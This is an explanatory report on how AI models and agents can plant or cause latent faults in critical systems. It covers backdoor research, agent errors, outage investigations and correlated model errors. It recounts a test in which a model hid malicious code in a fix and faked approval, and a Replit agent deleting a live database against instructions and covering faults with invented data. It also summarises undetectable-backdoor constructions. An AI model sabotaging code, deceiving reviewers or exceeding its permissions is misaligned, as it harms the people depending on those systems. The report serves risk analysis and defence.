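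### Models that act on an aim of their own

The last possible source is the model itself. It might insert a fault that no one asked for, either to finish its task or because it has a lasting aim that its developer never intended. There is some evidence for the first possibility.

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In ten of the runs, a model acted against real targets on the internet. In the most serious case, the model picked the wrong open-source project, offered it a genuine bug fix with a malicious program hidden inside, and used a second account to fake approval. Jia Tan also combined ordinary contributions with invented supporters, but did so over years rather than within a single test.

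The model was trying to complete a challenge that people had set, so the incident is not evidence of a hidden long-term aim. A project that accepted the change would have had the same planted fault whatever the model's motive.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published several assessments of the danger that its models might act against people's interests, including by planting faults. The first was Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. The wording of the overall rating has changed since then:

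| Date | Models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | those in use in summer 2025 | very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| August 2026 | later models, including unreleased ones | low |

The April wording comes from the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The August rating comes from the news site SiliconANGLE, which reports that Anthropic raised the rating because of recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models. When the August report came out, Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts of the British test.

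These ratings use words, not frequencies, to describe contributions to very serious or catastrophic outcomes, so they do not give the chance that a model will plant a fault in a customer's code. Anthropic's February report on Opus 4.6 does identify the danger that models which write a large amount of critical code might insert vulnerabilities and exploit them. But according to METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, the specific route the report examines is code backdoors that help future misaligned models. A fault in a single town's chlorine controller could hurt many people without being such a backdoor.

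Outside review is valuable because a company that rates the risk of its own product has an interest in a low rating. METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's pilot report and agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low. Anthropic is less confident about data poisoning, and expects backdoors from deliberate poisoning to be "especially difficult to catch", according to a passage quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*. A model could therefore have a low overall risk rating and still contain a narrow backdoor that its developer missed.

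### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Classifiers are trained models that sort inputs into categories, such as payments to approve and payments to refuse. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest trainer can give a classifier a backdoor that no test can detect in a practical amount of time.

Their construction for testers who can only query the model uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but others can check the signature. The classifier's backdoor activates only on inputs that carry the attacker's signature, so a tester would have to forge one to trigger it. The XZ Utils backdoor depended on a secret key in a similar way.

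For certain training methods, the paper also shows that even a tester with the complete model and all its training data cannot tell whether it has a backdoor, although the attacker controlled only the random numbers used in training. Both results assume, as much of modern cryptography does, that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any practical computer to solve. They rule out a scanner that finds every backdoor in every classifier. They don't show that any particular model contains a backdoor, and the second result does not cover language models in general.

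Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an outsider who can only poison the training data has less power than a dishonest trainer. The proof covers the common kind of poisoning in which the attacker supplies examples with chosen answers. If training on 1,000 such examples teaches the model to recognize the trigger, a defender with 1,000 labelled examples of the same kind can run the same training and get a working trigger detector. If the trigger rule is too hard for the defender to learn, the attacker's training fails as well. In experiments on four language models, the attack and the defender's detector both succeeded when the rule was easy, and both did no better than chance when it was hard.

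However, the defender needs examples of the trigger, and Kaneko treats finding them as a separate problem. A waterworks might not have an example until after the incident it wanted to prevent.

Another defense is to make the backdoor harmless without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) proved in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that this is sometimes possible, even when the backdoor is undetectable. Their techniques draw on random self-reducibility.

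Suppose a trained model sets the chlorine pump, and the correct dose is always 2 milligrams per litre of water. An attacker has planted a backdoor triggered by a flow of exactly 120 litres per second. To get the setting for 120 without giving the model that input, the operator picks a random number, say 37, and asks the model for the settings at 157 and 37. The answers should be 314 and 74 milligrams per second, and the difference is 240, the correct setting for 120.

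If the model is wrong on 1% of random flows, the chance that either of the two answers is wrong is at most 2%. The operator can run the procedure five times with new random numbers and take the majority result, which brings the chance of a wrong setting below 1 in 10,000. The procedure doesn't require access to the model's weights, so an operator could use it with a model from an outside supplier.

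The defence works only because the correct answer for one flow follows from the correct answers for others. Goldwasser and colleagues stress that it depends on such properties of the true answers, which the attacker cannot change. Some control and forecasting tasks may have these properties, but writing a billing program does not, because nobody can add a random amount to the request and then subtract it from the code.

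## Errors made by AI that changes or runs live systems

An AI agent can cause a failure without writing any code. It may delete a table of customer records, change an alarm limit, or install a patch (an update that repairs a flaw) at a bad moment. A reviewer can still read a faulty line of code years later, but an operating error may leave no file to inspect. A deletion takes seconds, and a wrong setting looks just like one an engineer chose.

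Some teams reduce this problem by requiring agents to change servers through infrastructure-as-code files, which colleagues can review. This works for whatever the files cover, but an agent with a command line and a password can often change servers directly.

These errors are also harder to investigate. Investigators can rerun a faulty program and watch it fail, but a model given the same instructions may act differently the second time, and the live system has changed since the first. They therefore rely mostly on logs, which often come from the agent itself or from the system it changed.

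### One change, step by step

A change to a live system has four steps: observe, decide, act and confirm. Suppose the waterworks has an agent that clears up false alarms, and every night an alarm indicates that the chlorine has dropped below 1 milligram per litre.

The agent first looks up the chlorine level in the database behind the operator's screen and finds 2.0. But the sensor that feeds the database lost its connection last week, and the screen still shows the last value it received. The alarm has its own working sensor, and the chlorine really is low.

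Given a reading of 2.0, the agent decides that the alarm is too sensitive and that its limit should be 0.1 instead of 1. An engineer who read the agent's explanation would find nothing wrong with the reasoning, because the mistake is in the data.

The agent then sends the new limit, and the server returns "success". This means only that the server stored the number. It would return the same response even if it passed the number on to all twelve pumping stations instead of one.

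To confirm the repair, the agent waits a night, sees that the alarm stayed quiet and closes the ticket. But a limit of 0.1 silences a correct alarm as well as a false one, so this check was almost certain to pass. The agent never compared anything with the real chlorine level, so the check had no test oracle. The town now drinks poorly disinfected water, while the log records a false alarm, a repair and a successful test.

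A tired engineer could make the same mistakes, but an agent can make many more changes than people can check. If it handles 200 tickets a night and gets 99% right, two are wrong, but all 200 look solved. A supervisor who rechecks ten at random has about a 10% chance of picking at least one of the two.

### Agents that deleted databases

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company that sells AI coding tools. He had told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but it deleted the live database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. Lemkin said that the agent then told him he could not restore the data, and that he restored it anyway. He also said the agent had earlier covered up faults with invented data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and announced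 that the company would keep live databases separate from those used in development.

The agent later wrote that it had "panicked", which many news reports repeated. A model will produce an explanation whenever someone asks for one, so the statement is poor evidence of why the agent deleted the database.

Alexey Grigorev, who runs an online school for data engineers, described a similar loss in early 2026. He used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Terraform, a program that keeps a list of the machines it manages. The list was missing from Grigorev's new computer, so Terraform began building duplicates of existing machines. He asked the agent to remove the duplicates. It loaded an old copy of the list, which described the live system, and told Terraform to delete everything on it. This deleted the database and its automatic backups, but Amazon, which hosted them, found another copy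 and restored the data about a day later.

Terraform carried out the agent's command exactly, so the error was in the observe step. The agent was wrong about what the list contained.

Both owners soon noticed the deletion because an application stops working without its database. An agent that deleted one record in a thousand would be much harder to catch. Both accounts come from the owners themselves and concern small businesses, so they don't show how often agents delete databases or whether this has happened at a utility.

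### Amazon's disputed outages

In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, had caused a 13-hour interruption at the company's cloud division, Amazon Web Services, the previous December. According to the newspaper's sources, Kiro had decided to delete and rebuild an environment. Amazon blamed user error, specifically access permissions that were too broad, and said the interruption affected a single service in one Chinese region.

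These accounts are compatible, because an agent can choose a destructive action that narrower permissions would have blocked. Amazon fairly points out that an engineer with the same permissions could have done the same damage, but an engineer might not have chosen to.

A few weeks later, the *Financial Times* and CNBC reported on an internal Amazon meeting about several outages, according to IT Brew's *What to do about troubles with AI-generated code*. A briefing note for the meeting listed generative AI as a contributing factor and said that "best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established" for its use. An Amazon spokesperson told IT Brew that only one of the outages was related to AI, that none involved AI-generated code, and that Amazon Web Services was not involved. Amazon said elsewhere that in that one outage, an engineer had followed wrong advice that an AI tool took from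 an outdated internal wiki.

If that is right, it was an operating error in which the tool used outdated information and an engineer acted on it. The logs would presumably record only the engineer's action. Amazon can truthfully say that no AI-written code was involved, even though AI may have contributed to the outage. The number of such cases is disputed, and outsiders cannot settle it without Amazon's incident reports.

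### The patching explanation for November 2026

The Microsoft 365 outage on 12 November 2026 was the first of several failures within a week. The Federal Aviation Administration, which runs American air traffic control, stopped departures nationwide the next day. JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, had trouble processing transactions on 16 November. The National Security Agency's classified network also failed, as did Apple's iCloud and Apple Pay.

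Bank executives and the NSA blamed the US outages on hurried patches for flaws that AI models had found, according to a *Washington Sun* report based on three unnamed people. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays that report, which Stanciuc's own outlet had not verified. Mark Warner, the incoming chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, gave the same explanation after talking to experts at JPMorgan, Apple and the NSA, according to WVTF's *Sen. Mark Warner doesn't believe rogue AI or a foreign actors are* (2026).

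The number of patches makes this plausible. Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 security flaws in October 2026, compared with about 170 a year earlier, according to Stanciuc. If one fix in 10,000 takes down an important service at a given bank, the chance of at least one such failure in a month is 1.7% with 170 fixes and 13% with 1,400. The real increase could be larger, because organisations in a hurry also test less. Yuval Itzchakov of the security company A Security says in Khaleej Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages* (2026) that emergency patches go into core systems within hours, often without full testing.

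Delaying patches is also risky, because no one knows in advance which flaws attackers will use. Of some 100,000 flaws that researchers and companies disclosed in 2026, attackers are known to have used 1,363 (1.4%), according to Khaleej Times, so many of the hurried patches probably closed holes that nobody would have used. In Forlini (2026), *'A failure of implementation'*, Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance compares the outages to closing a cracked bridge for repairs. He expects the number of patches to peak and then fall as companies fix the underlying problems.

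Whether patches caused any particular outage is a separate question. *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays* (Bussewitz and Sweet, 2026) reports JPMorgan's explanation, *JPMorgan Chase Outage* (Outlook India) reports the FBI's, and *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far* (IANS, 2026) reports the NSA's.

| Outage | The operator's explanation | What others say | Unknown |
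|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | a software bug in an on-premise system (Bussewitz and Sweet) | an FBI official traced it to a software release that day (Outlook India); Warner's office blames botched patches (Forlini) | whether the release repaired a security flaw, and whether AI had found that flaw |
| NSA | scheduled maintenance (IANS) | Warner's office blames botched patches (Forlini) | what the maintenance changed |
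| Apple | has not called it an attack (Stanciuc) | Warner blames patching (WVTF) | which change, if any, caused it |
| United Airlines, 16 November | an internal system outage, since resolved (Bussewitz and Sweet) | no specific claim about patches | the cause |

"Maintenance", "release" and "patch" can all describe the same event, so these explanations are compatible, though none confirms the others. That day's release may have introduced JPMorgan's bug or triggered a latent fault that was years old.

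It is unclear how many banks had an outage. Forlini names Bank of America and Wells Fargo alongside JPMorgan, but Bussewitz and Sweet report that Bank of America's own services worked and that the trouble elsewhere seemed to be limited to transactions with Chase. The head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, called JPMorgan's outage "an isolated incident". His office still plans to check whether everything it heard was correct, according to an unnamed source in Khaleej Times.

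Administration officials say the outages were not connected. That doesn't rule out the patching explanation, because the NSA and a bank could each have rushed a different patch for the same reason.

Even if Warner is right, AI's known part in these outages was finding the flaws. These accounts contain no claim that a model wrote or installed a faulty patch. AI may still have influenced the people who did. Amit Shah, who runs the AI company InstaLILY, tells Forlini that the person who approves a patch sees a recommendation but not the systems it affects. This is a weakness in the decide step. Shah was speaking generally, though, and did not claim to know what happened at JPMorgan or the NSA.

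The two outages with the most public detail fit the patching explanation worst. Microsoft had installed its faulty change in July, slowly and in stages, and the FAA's trouble began with a router. The people who blame patching also have some reason to prefer that explanation. A bank looks better if its systems failed while it was hurrying to protect customers than if it mishandled a routine release, and Warner is proposing a law on the disclosure of AI risks. The explanation may well be correct for some of the outages, but nobody has published evidence for it in any of them.

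### The FAA ground stop

The FAA's network depends on a contractor, L3Harris. According to Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide*, L3Harris technicians failed to install a router at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October. A technician returned on 13 November and went ahead although the router was difficult to configure. He didn't know that the main fibre-optic line had a defect. His work sent a large amount of traffic over a backup copper line.

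Data from the new Juniper router overwhelmed Cisco routers. Older equipment received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. From about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, 17 of the 22 regional control centres had unstable communications. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the network recovered after L3Harris blocked the Arkansas site and a radar site in Texas. Flights resumed at 8:15 p.m.

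The companies agree on much of this sequence but not on who was at fault. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router, which the recent switch from copper to fibre made worse. Cisco says in its analysis that the two types work together if the installer integrates them properly, as the *Wall Street Journal* describes in Hindustan Times' *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop*. According to Cisco, L3Harris had switched on a broadcasting feature in routers at the edge of the network, although such routers belong at its centre. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which owns Juniper, says its device worked "exactly as it was configured and did not fail", according to Burke (2026), in *L3Harris Technologies*.

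The companies also disagree about who should repair the fault. L3Harris says it has asked "the router manufacturer" for a software change. Hewlett Packard Enterprise says it received no such request, and the *Journal*'s sources say the request went to Cisco.

Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told the Senate that L3Harris would not hand over the logs, but the company says FAA officials have had access to them since 14 November. An operator that relies on a contractor's logs may be unable to find out quickly what the contractor did, and the same would apply to an outside supplier's AI agent.

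There is no sign that AI was involved. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford said the next day that he had no evidence of AI-related issues, according to TPR's *FAA blames Friday's ground stop on 'equipment issue' during telecoms network upgrade* (2026). The maker of an AI tool that the FAA has begun to introduce also denied any connection. Thompson's *Warner on recent tech outages* (2026) reports that Warner blames patching for other outages but not for this one.

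The ground stop shows how a person can make an operating error without noticing it. The technician acted on a wrong belief about the line, and the damage appeared in control centres far from where he was working. Tracing the trouble to Arkansas took hours and the help of an FAA employee. According to Cisco's analysis, L3Harris was slow to detect the instability, which prolonged the disruption. Hindustan Times reported that a similar outage in 2009 followed a router upgrade by L3Harris's predecessor, and that the system that should have warned engineers about overloaded routers had failed.

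### How long an agent's action can go unnoticed

The search for the faulty router took only hours because thousands of grounded passengers made it urgent. An agent's action can go unnoticed for much longer if it disrupts nothing. In June 2026, an AI agent gained unauthorised access to the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The access was discovered in August, and notification followed in September.

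Based only on the months, the access was discovered between 32 and 91 days after it happened, and notification came between 63 and 121 days after it. An operator that deletes its logs after 30 days would have had none left from the day of the access by the time of discovery, and one that deletes them after 90 days might have deleted that day's logs a day before the discovery.

Delays like this also let errors pile up. If the waterworks' agent leaves two wrong settings a night and nobody notices for 32 to 91 days, it will have left 64 to 182 wrong settings, and later changes may depend on some of the early ones.

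The known delays are probably shorter than average, because a case is recorded only after someone discovers it. For example, an access from October 2026 that takes five months to discover cannot be in any count made before March 2027.

Complete records help only once somebody reads them. In August, for example, Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts of the British security test.

### Gradual drift in AI controllers

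Some AI models run equipment continuously, for example by setting a pump's speed every few seconds. Such a model's decisions can get slightly worse each week, even if no single action is clearly wrong, because conditions no longer match its training data or because the equipment wears out. Engineers call both kinds of change *drift*.

Suppose the waterworks has a model that adjusts the pump until a sensor in the outlet pipe reads 2.0 milligrams of chlorine per litre. Deposits build up on the sensor, so that each week it detects 1% less of the chlorine than the week before. The model adds more chlorine to make up for it. After *n* weeks the true level is

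2.0 / 0.99^*n*.

After half a year the true level is 2.6 milligrams, and after 69 weeks it reaches the alarm limit of 4. If the alarm uses the same sensor, it doesn't go off, because the reading is still 2.0. An alarm for sudden changes wouldn't go off either, since the true level rises by only about 0.14% a day. An independent sensor would reveal the difference between the reading and the true level.

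A simple controller without AI would make the same mistake, but its engineers might notice sooner. With a fixed formula, they know how fast the pump should run, and 30% more chlorine per litre would look odd. A trained model may also use temperature, rainfall and the time of year, so engineers can't easily tell whether the extra chlorine is a sensible response to warm water or a sign of a dirty sensor.

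In *Temporal Quality Degradation in AI Models*, Vela and colleagues (2022) measured how common such decline is. They trained models on 32 datasets from health care, transport, finance and weather, then tested them on later data without retraining. Performance got worse over time in 91% of cases. They could measure this because they had the correct answers for the later data, which the operators of a plant with one dirty sensor do not have.

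Hospitals have seen drift in live use. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) describes how the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The pandemic had changed the mix of patients, and the model was raising false alarms. Staff notice false alarms because the alarms interrupt their work. If the change had made the model miss sick patients instead, it would have raised fewer alarms, and the hospital might have taken longer to find the problem.

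The usual remedy for drift is to retrain the model on recent data, but this can make a sensor problem worse. The waterworks' recent records all come from the dirty sensor, so a retrained model learns that the higher dose is normal. The model is also accurate by the usual measure, because it correctly predicts the sensor's readings. When a technician cleans the sensor after half a year, the reading jumps from 2.0 to 2.6, and the operator may well suspect that the cleaning made the sensor inaccurate.

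## Shared suppliers and shared faults

A waterworks whose software confuses US and imperial gallons can put too much chlorine in a town's water. If a hundred waterworks got that conversion routine from the same source, the error could affect a hundred towns, possibly at the same time. Engineers call this a *common-mode failure*, in which supposedly separate systems fail on the same input or for the same cause.

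Suppose 100 operators each have a 1% chance of carrying a certain fault. On average one of them has it, no matter where they get their software. But the chance of a widespread problem depends heavily on how many sources they use:

| | Average number with the fault | Chance that nobody has it | Chance that ten or more have it | Chance that all 100 have it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 independent sources | 1 | 37% | 1 in 13 million | practically zero |
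| Five independent suppliers with 20 operators each | 1 | 95% | 4.9% | 1 in 10 billion |
| One supplier | 1 | 99% | 1% | 1% |

A problem that affects ten or more operators is more likely with five suppliers than with one, because any of the five could have a fault. But with five suppliers, such a problem almost never affects more than 20 operators. This limit matters because a hospital can send patients to neighbouring hospitals only if their systems still work.

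A silent failure is also harder to detect when many sites share it. An inspector who compares a hundred waterworks might notice one that uses 20% more chlorine than the rest, but if a shared fault makes them all use 20% too much, none will stand out.

### Where operators depend on the same source

Operators can share a fault through at least five kinds of supplier, and a supplier's repair helps more in some cases than others.

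| Shared source | How one fault reaches many operators | What the supplier's repair changes |
|---|---|---|
| Coding model | similar requests produce the same faulty code | only code written afterwards |
| Agent product | an update changes what every customer's agent does | only later actions |
| Open-source package | many programs contain a copy | each program, once its owner installs the new version |
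| Cloud service | customers rely on the same machines and settings | all customers, within hours or days |
| Maker of industrial controllers | many plants run the same built-in software | each device, once the plant can update it |

Market shares give a rough idea of the concentration. Amazon Web Services has about 30% of the cloud market and Microsoft's Azure 20%, according to ITPro's *The Microsoft Azure outage explained*. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in mid-2025 that Anthropic had 42% of the market for coding models and OpenAI 21%. That estimate is old for such a fast-moving market. There seem to be no public figures on which models utilities, hospitals or controller makers use.

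Such shares can understate the problem, because different brands may contain the same parts. In 2023 Microsoft's researchers reported 15 security flaws in a software kit from the German company CODESYS, which more than 500 manufacturers build into their devices. A utility that buys controllers from two makers as a precaution may get the same fault in both. IBTimes Australia reports that the Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026 also hit Anthropic and OpenAI, so two competing AI suppliers can depend on the same third company.

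### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, Windows computers crashed at about the same time at airlines, hospitals, banks, broadcasters and emergency call centres in many countries. The organisations all used Falcon, a security program made by CrowdStrike. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed, less than 1% of all Windows computers. The damage was large because many of CrowdStrike's customers are big organisations that other people depend on.

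CrowdStrike's own analysis traced the crash to a missing value. Falcon looks for signs of an attack by comparing values from the computer with patterns in files that CrowdStrike updates often. From February 2024, one type of pattern had room for 21 values, but Falcon supplied only 20. This did no harm at first because the tests and the early files accepted anything as the 21st value, so Falcon never tried to read it. On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out the first file that required a particular 21st value. Falcon tried to read the missing value, and because part of Falcon runs in the core of Windows, the whole computer crashed.

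An automatic check had approved the file because the check also assumed 21 values. Customers could delay updates to the program itself, but CrowdStrike sent these pattern files to everyone at once. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed machines could no longer start normally to receive a correction, so technicians had to repair them one at a time.

Nothing in the company's analysis suggests that AI wrote the file or the program. The case still shows how far one latent fault can spread through a shared supplier, whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

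### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Choosing a different coding model from its neighbours helps an operator avoid a common fault only if the models make different mistakes. If the models make the same mistakes, having the five suppliers in the first table is more like having one.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. In one collection, with 71 models, each question had three wrong options, so two models picking among them at random would agree a third of the time, but the models agreed 60% of the time. In another, with 349 models and usually nine wrong options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different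 companies.

Models' wrong answers can match more often than random picking would predict because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. People who don't know how many litres are in a US gallon, for example, may well choose the imperial figure too. This makes the results weaker evidence that the models are alike inside, but operators still face the risk because a tempting mistake still ends up in everyone's software.

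Accurate models also agree often simply because they are both right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for this with a measure called CAPA:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Two models that each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 1/3, or 81.3%, of the questions if their mistakes were independent. If they agree on 88%, their similarity is (0.88 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813), or about 0.36. A similarity of zero would mean that they agree no more often than independent models of the same accuracy. The full measure also uses the probability each model gave every option.

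Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes.

Newer models show the same pattern in at least one task. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but the three made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent models would. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56. By the usual formula for *n* sources with average correlation *ρ*, they provided as much independent information as

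*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4 models.

The errors of these strong models were almost uncorrelated with those of much smaller models (0.07 on average, in a slightly larger group). A weak model can therefore add more independent information than another strong one, but a vote among the three strong models was still more accurate than a vote that mixed strong and weak models.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, accounted better for questions that draw many models to the same wrong answer. They tested 38 models on ten sets of questions and, for each pair, used the other 36 models to estimate how strongly each question attracts a particular wrong answer. Pairs still shared mistakes more often than this predicted. They also measured how similar two models' writing is by how well a compression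 program can shrink their texts together. The least similar pairs had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the most similar pairs (0.086 against 0.167). An operator that wants a different second model might do better to compare the models' output than their brands, though the link between similar writing and shared mistakes was modest once the researchers controlled for other differences.

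### Evidence from code

Writing a program can go wrong in many more ways than choosing an answer. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested code directly in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. The team discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests and recorded which further tests the others failed.

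If two programs each fail 5 of 20 tests independently, they should share about 5 × 5 / 20 = 1.25 failures. On average, 65.9% of the pairs shared significantly more failures than this calculation predicts. For extreme inputs, such as the largest size a problem allows, the figure was 71.8%. Some of the overlap occurs because some tests are harder than others in the same group, whereas the calculation treats them as equally difficult.

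The team also read about 650 of the faulty programs. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault: they used overall quantities such as the size of a grid and ignored how the values in it were arranged. Two programs can therefore fail different tests and still share a fault. (The section on independently written versions deals with what this means for systems that run several programs side by side.)

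In Nogueira's experiment, stronger models shared fewer failures with other models, which contradicts the multiple-choice studies. The stronger models apparently avoided simple mistakes that the weaker ones had in common. The team did not test the largest frontier models, and its strongest was GPT-OSS, an open model from 2025, so we don't yet know whether the best current coding models fail alike when they write programs.

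Security flaws also recur across models, though the evidence is weaker than it looks. Kahn and Hastings (2026), in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, gave ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini the same three office tasks. Nine of the 17 types of weakness appeared in code from all three. However, an AI tool reviewed the code. It was instructed to list at most five problems per script, and it listed exactly five for each of the nine scripts. This method partly explains the near-equal totals.

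Shared faults should be more likely among operators that use the same model. *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026) found that each model has its own typical weaknesses, which it repeats in unrelated applications. Many of these weaknesses persist when the user rewords the request, so engineers who each write their own instructions may still get the same flaw.

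Human choices limit this effect. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) studied 61,565 programs that people had submitted to data-science competitions since 2019. The programs' wording has become more alike since AI assistants arrived, but Burtch found no such change in their overall approach to the problems. The clearest convergence was in the starting number for random calculations, which can usually be any number. By May 2026, 91.9% of the programs that set one used 42, a joke from a Douglas Adams novel. The number was already popular before AI, but its share rose much faster after ChatGPT appeared.

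Burtch suggests that people keep control of the choices they care about and leave the rest to the model. If that also holds for infrastructure, it is only partly reassuring, because the model will fill in details that engineers leave out. An engineer at a waterworks will specify the chlorine dose but may not mention how long to wait for the pump to reply, or whether the meter uses US or imperial gallons. Faults in such details are the most likely to be shared by many operators.

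Nobody has firmly established why models make similar mistakes. *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (2025) considers training data the most plausible origin of shared security flaws. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which found similar errors in the forecasts of three models, adds similar designs and training on human feedback as possible causes. Hossain and colleagues tried one kind of feedback training on three small models, and the models' errors became slightly less correlated. This small experiment is weak evidence against feedback training as the main cause.

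### When a shared supplier makes faults easier to find

Sharing a program can also help operators find and repair faults sooner. Suppose a fault causes one failure per 1,000 days at each operator, and the staff always notice and report it. An operator with its own program has to find the fault itself, and will wait 1,000 days on average for the first failure. If 100 operators use the same program, the first report comes after about 10 days. The supplier can then send a repair to everyone, and most of the other 99 will never have that failure.

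In general, the average wait for the first report is

1 / (*n* × *f* × *r*),

where *n* is the number of operators, *f* the chance of a failure per operator per day, and *r* the chance that someone notices and reports it. If the failures are silent and only one in 1,000 gets reported, the wait in the example rises from 10 days to 10,000, or about 27 years. By then the operators will have had around 1,000 failures between them.

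The Azure outage of October 2025 is an example of the favourable case. A wrong configuration change disrupted websites and services at Alaska Airlines, Heathrow airport and the British bank NatWest, and interrupted proceedings at the Scottish Parliament. A software fault had disabled the protection that should have blocked the change. But the failure was obvious, and ITPro reports that Microsoft spotted it within 20 minutes. The company restored an earlier configuration for all customers and resolved the outage in about eight hours.

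Wide use may not expose a fault that causes no visible failure in normal use. Log4j, a free package that many Java programs use to keep records, had a flaw from 2013 that let attackers run their own commands on a server. The flaw became public only in December 2021. Millions of people used programs that contained it, but normal use caused no failure for them to report. Microsoft 365's roughly 430 million users also did not expose its July 2026 fault before November, because it did visible harm only under an unusual load.

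Having many users also helps less when a fault affects them all at once. If many electricity suppliers use the billing program that mishandles the repeated hour in autumn, they all send out wrong bills after the same night, so none of them can learn from an earlier failure at another company.

A large supplier can also afford test laboratories and round-the-clock engineers that a small town's waterworks cannot. Its size doesn't guarantee good testing, though. CrowdStrike had the money to release its pattern files in stages but did so only after the outage.

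AI-written code loses one of the main advantages of a shared supplier, which is that a single repair can fix a fault for every customer. If a developer corrects a model that confuses US and imperial gallons, the routines it has already written stay wrong, perhaps in a hundred different programs. The developer may not know where those routines are, and an engineer who finds the fault in one waterworks has no list of others to warn. Each operator therefore has to find and repair the shared fault alone.

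### Supervision of critical suppliers in the EU and the UK

Financial regulators in the EU and the UK now supervise some shared suppliers directly. The EU does this under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. The act requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers and to consider whether they depend too much on any one supplier. European authorities can designate a supplier as critical if its failure would affect many or important firms and those firms could not easily replace it. The authorities can then inspect the supplier, demand information and recommend changes.

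By July 2026 the authorities had designated 19 suppliers, according to National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System* (2026). Their list, published in November 2025, includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP and Bloomberg, but no company that mainly develops language models.

The UK has a similar regime for what it calls critical third parties. The Treasury chooses the suppliers, and the Bank of England and two other regulators supervise them. The first four, designated from 13 July 2026, were the British or European branches of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. In November the Treasury named five more, including BlackRock and Bloomberg (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

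These suppliers must test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents, according to Verdict's *UK to regulate major cloud firms to boost financial system resilience* (2026). They must also communicate openly and promptly with the firms that rely on them, according to the Bank of England's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties* (2026). These rules should help with failures that someone has noticed, because other firms can then learn of one firm's trouble.

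Neither regime excludes AI developers. DORA's definition of a technology service is broad enough to cover a language model that a bank uses over the internet, so the bank would have to list the contract in its register even if the developer is not designated as critical. In Britain, Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended in January 2026 that the Treasury designate AI and cloud providers that are critical to finance. After the first four designations, the committee said that the government may also need to consider specific AI firms, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026). None of the six firms named above as designated in Britain is a specialist AI developer, but that list leaves out three others.

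Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to language models through their clouds, so supervision may indirectly cover some models. In the UK, this depends on how a bank uses the model, because oversight covers only a supplier's systemic services to the financial sector, according to National Law Review.

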